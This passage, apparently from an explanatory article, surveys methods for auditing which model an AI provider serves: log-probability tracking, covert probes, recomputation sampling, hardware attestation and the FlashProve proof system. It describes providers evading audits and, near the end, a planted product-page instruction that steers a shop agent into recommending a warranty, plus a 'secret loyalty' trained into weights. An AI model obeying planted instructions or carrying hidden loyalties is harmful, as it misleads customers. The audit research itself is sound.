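The benchmark scores didn't always fall. On one set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored 33.2%, higher than the original's 29.6%. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can also blame a low score on the sampling settings.

For the other two tactics, Cai and colleagues rely mostly on argument. The argument is strong for known test questions, since a provider that answers them with the declared model will pass. They also cite a case in which several major providers removed or limited a setting that adjusts the scores of chosen tokens, after researchers published a way to use it to reconstruct a model's full set of scores.

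### Do the findings on log probabilities conflict?

Cai and colleagues compared log probabilities from the same model on two types of processor and two kinds of serving software. Even at temperature zero, the values differed within the first 20 tokens. They conclude that log probabilities are the strongest check that needs only software, but not accurate enough. They also write that log probabilities can reliably reveal quantisation, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Their experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it measured how much the values vary between honest systems, not how often a test would reach the wrong verdict.

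Log probability tracking, by contrast, detected a single step of fine-tuning in controlled experiments. The two results are compatible because Cai and colleagues consider an auditor who compares an endpoint with a trusted copy on her own machine, while log probability tracking compares the endpoint with its own earlier outputs.

Suppose a token has a log probability of −0.50 on the auditor's copy and −0.58 at the endpoint, only because the serving software differs. The auditor can't tell whether the gap of 0.08 comes from the software or from a quantised model. But if the endpoint's average has stayed within 0.01 of −0.58 for weeks, a move to −0.62 stands out, although it's half as large. The software's constant effect cancels out when she compares the endpoint with its own past results, but she still can't tell from them which model it ran at the start.

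The objections about access and evasion apply to both comparisons. A provider can stop returning log probabilities, or return genuine ones only for requests that look like audits. An audit that sends the single letter "x" every hour and asks for one token is very easy to recognise.

### Harder probes to recognise

An auditor can make a test harder to recognise by sending questions that real users ask, each only once, as the rank-based test does. But the cheapest tests tend to use the strangest requests, such as border inputs or repeated demands for a random number, which customers rarely send. Natural wording also doesn't hide the account, the network address or the timing of the requests. To disguise these, the auditor could buy access as an ordinary customer and spread her questions over normal working hours.

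She can also keep some probes private. Publishing probes lets other people repeat her test, but it also lets the provider prepare for it. Suppose she writes 80 one-word prompts, publishes a random 40 and keeps the rest secret. Because the split is random, an honest provider's endpoint should be about equally far from the reference on both halves. A distance of 0.14 on the public prompts, typical of a single model in Bruckner's data, and 0.46 on the private ones, typical of two different models, would be strong evidence that somebody had prepared the endpoint for the public test.

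Once the auditor sends a private probe, the provider can find it in its logs, so she needs a supply of new ones. Collecting the reference answers can also expose the probes to the provider she is auditing, unless she runs a trusted copy of the model on her own machine, or is auditing a relay and buys the answers directly from the official endpoint. To show that she didn't choose the probes to suit the result, she can publish a hash of the list before the audit and the list itself later.

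An auditor can avoid separate probes by checking the outcomes of real work. Each week, the shop could have an experienced employee review 100 randomly chosen refund decisions. If model A decides 90% of such claims correctly and the substitute 70%, the difference will usually be obvious within a week. The provider can't give the reviewed claims special treatment, because the shop picks them only after the agent has decided them.

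This shows whether the shop gets good decisions, which may be what it cares about most, but not which model made them. A substitute that decides 89% of claims correctly would pass, and most of the 8-bit copies in the table probably would too.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

A verifier can also choose afterwards which computations to check. The provider keeps a short record of the model's internal numbers for every answer. The verifier later picks some answers, runs the declared weights over each prompt and answer, and compares the resulting numbers with the provider's record. Checking an answer takes less time than generating it, because the model can process a finished text all at once instead of one token at a time.

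TOPLOC, a scheme from 2025, records a compact encoding of the largest values in the model's last internal layer. One version of DiFR stores a few random weighted sums of the internal numbers, known as random projections. According to the abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme, this version detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens and transmits 25% to 75% less data than existing methods. Two tokens can be enough because each comes with thousands of internal numbers, whereas an auditor who sees only text gets only the token itself. Four-bit weights are an easy case, though, and Model Equality Testing also detected them every time, from about 250 answers.

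If each check is reliable, random sampling is very effective against partial substitution. When a provider diverts 1% of requests to another model, 300 randomly chosen checks have a 95% chance of including at least one diverted answer. Less frequent checks can still deter cheating. If the provider saves one cent on each diverted answer and the verifier checks one answer in 1,000, a fine of more than $10 per detected substitution makes cheating unprofitable on average.

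The verifier needs the declared weights, so for a closed model it has to be someone the developer trusts with them. The verifier also has to allow for rounding differences between machines. Matching internal numbers show only that someone ran the declared weights over the text, so the verifier should also check that the declared model would plausibly have generated that text.

Several newer proposals combine sampling with cryptography. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of the computation and reveals randomly chosen parts of it. This takes less computation than a full proof but gives a weaker guarantee. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reports that auditing a small fraction of requests reduced throughput by less than 1%. It is also meant to detect providers that bill for more tokens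 than they produced. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, a research centre in Argentina, describes its protocol CommitLLM as a compromise between statistical fingerprinting, "which can be fooled", and full proofs, which it considers too expensive for commercial use.

### Trusted hardware

Cai and colleagues see the most promise in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter through software. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the programs that the server loads and signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's software verifies the signature and compares the hashes with published values. This process is called *attestation*. If one of these programs checks the weights against a published hash, the customer also learns which weights the server loaded.

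The company Tinfoil (2026) offers a service of this kind. It publishes a commitment to the weights, binds the server to that commitment and lets the customer's software check it on every request. Tinfoil calls this a very strong guarantee, but it is describing its own product.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens a second. With 64 requests at once, it fell by only 3%, from 971 to 943. They consider the second figure more relevant because commercial providers serve many customers at the same time. The slowdown might be different for a model that needs several processors.

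Attestation doesn't depend on how the model answers, so the provider gains nothing by recognising probes. But the customer now has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the provider has to buy suitable hardware and publish enough of its software for others to reproduce the hashes. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* also quotes an Nvidia document that excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from its guarantee for the H100. That exclusion matters more here than when a company uses the feature to keep hackers out, because the provider being checked may have the machine in its own building.

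### FlashProve

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic had publicly promised a prototype that ties a model's outputs to specific weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released one, FlashProve, built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

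The commitment $c$ is a short fingerprint of the weights. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, the provider proves a statement of this form:

$$\text{there are weights } W \text{ such that } \mathrm{Commit}(W)=c \text{ and } M_W(x)=y$$

$M_W$ is the model with weights $W$. The proof is a *zkSNARK*, a short proof that anyone can check quickly without learning the weights.

Checking a computation can take less work than repeating it. As a simple example, suppose a provider claims that multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. The verifier picks a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and checks whether $A(Br)=Cr$. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, while multiplying $A$ and $B$ directly takes a billion. If $C$ is wrong, each check has at least a one-in-two chance of detecting the error, and the chance that 20 checks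 with new random lists all miss it is less than one in a million.

The provider must not know $r$ when it makes its claim. The verifier can ensure this without a live exchange by computing $r$ from a hash of the claim, so that the provider must choose $C$ before it can learn $r$. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve, though far more elaborate, also uses hash functions to turn an interactive proof into one the provider can simply send.

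Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, of which only about 17 billion are active for each token. The figures below come from Razzaq and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the proving times per request follow from Razzaq's figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Provider commits to the weights | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
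| Customer downloads the commitment | 6.5 MB, once |
| Provider proves a request of 1,024 tokens | About a minute alone, or 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 |
| Customer downloads the proof | About 19 MB per request |
| Customer checks the proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

The customer doesn't need a graphics processor, but the provider needs a lot of graphics-processor time. Help Net Security reports that proving takes on average 72 times as much of it as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, needs to process the same text as a prompt. At the heaviest load, the average is 94 times. Proving one randomly chosen request in 100 would therefore take nearly as much processor time as processing all 100 texts. This is still a large improvement on an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*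 (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of 14.3 hours for VerInf to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

The proof covers a particular version of the model, which uses 4-bit weights and integer arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, and often draw tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's choices, and none matched at every position. An honest provider serving the model in the usual way would therefore fail an exact check.

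FlashProve also has a setting that accepts some deviations from the highest-scoring token. Ticong notes that a pass under this setting doesn't establish how the provider generated the text. The auditor has to choose a tolerance, as she did when comparing distributions, and a substitute that produces similar text might fall within it.

The customer also has to check which tokens a proof covers. The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, though checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the speed. She also needs the commitment to come from somebody who can vouch for it. If the suspected provider supplies it, the proof shows only that the provider used the weights it committed to, which might be the substitute model's.

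The software is another possible weak point. Anthropic wrote one verifier in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and a faster one in C++. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but only the Lean version has a formal guarantee. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. According to Ticong, the code repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artefact, and Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

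### A valid proof and a planted instruction

Suppose the shop's provider attaches a proof to every reply. A customer asks about a kettle, and the agent opens the product page with the hidden line about the extended warranty. The harness puts the page into the input $x$, and the declared model produces a recommendation $y$ to buy the warranty. The proof is valid because the declared weights do turn $x$ into $y$, but the customer still gets advice that a dishonest seller planted.

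A proof could expose an instruction that the provider itself secretly adds to the input. The shop has a copy of the input its harness sent, and a proof for a longer input wouldn't match it. The shop's customer couldn't make this check, because she knows only her own question. A provider with a legitimate but confidential system prompt would also need a way to include it in the proof without revealing it. For now, FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most agent runs, since one product page could fill the input.

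Attestation can cover more than the weights, including the serving software and a fixed system prompt, but it can't cover a page the agent opens later. Neither method shows that the declared model is safe, because a secret loyalty that its developer trained into it would be part of the committed weights.

Ristea and Mavroudis therefore treat attestation and behavioural fingerprinting as complementary. In the kettle example, a valid proof would let the shop rule out a model swap for that reply, but finding the planted line would still require the methods for detecting injected instructions.
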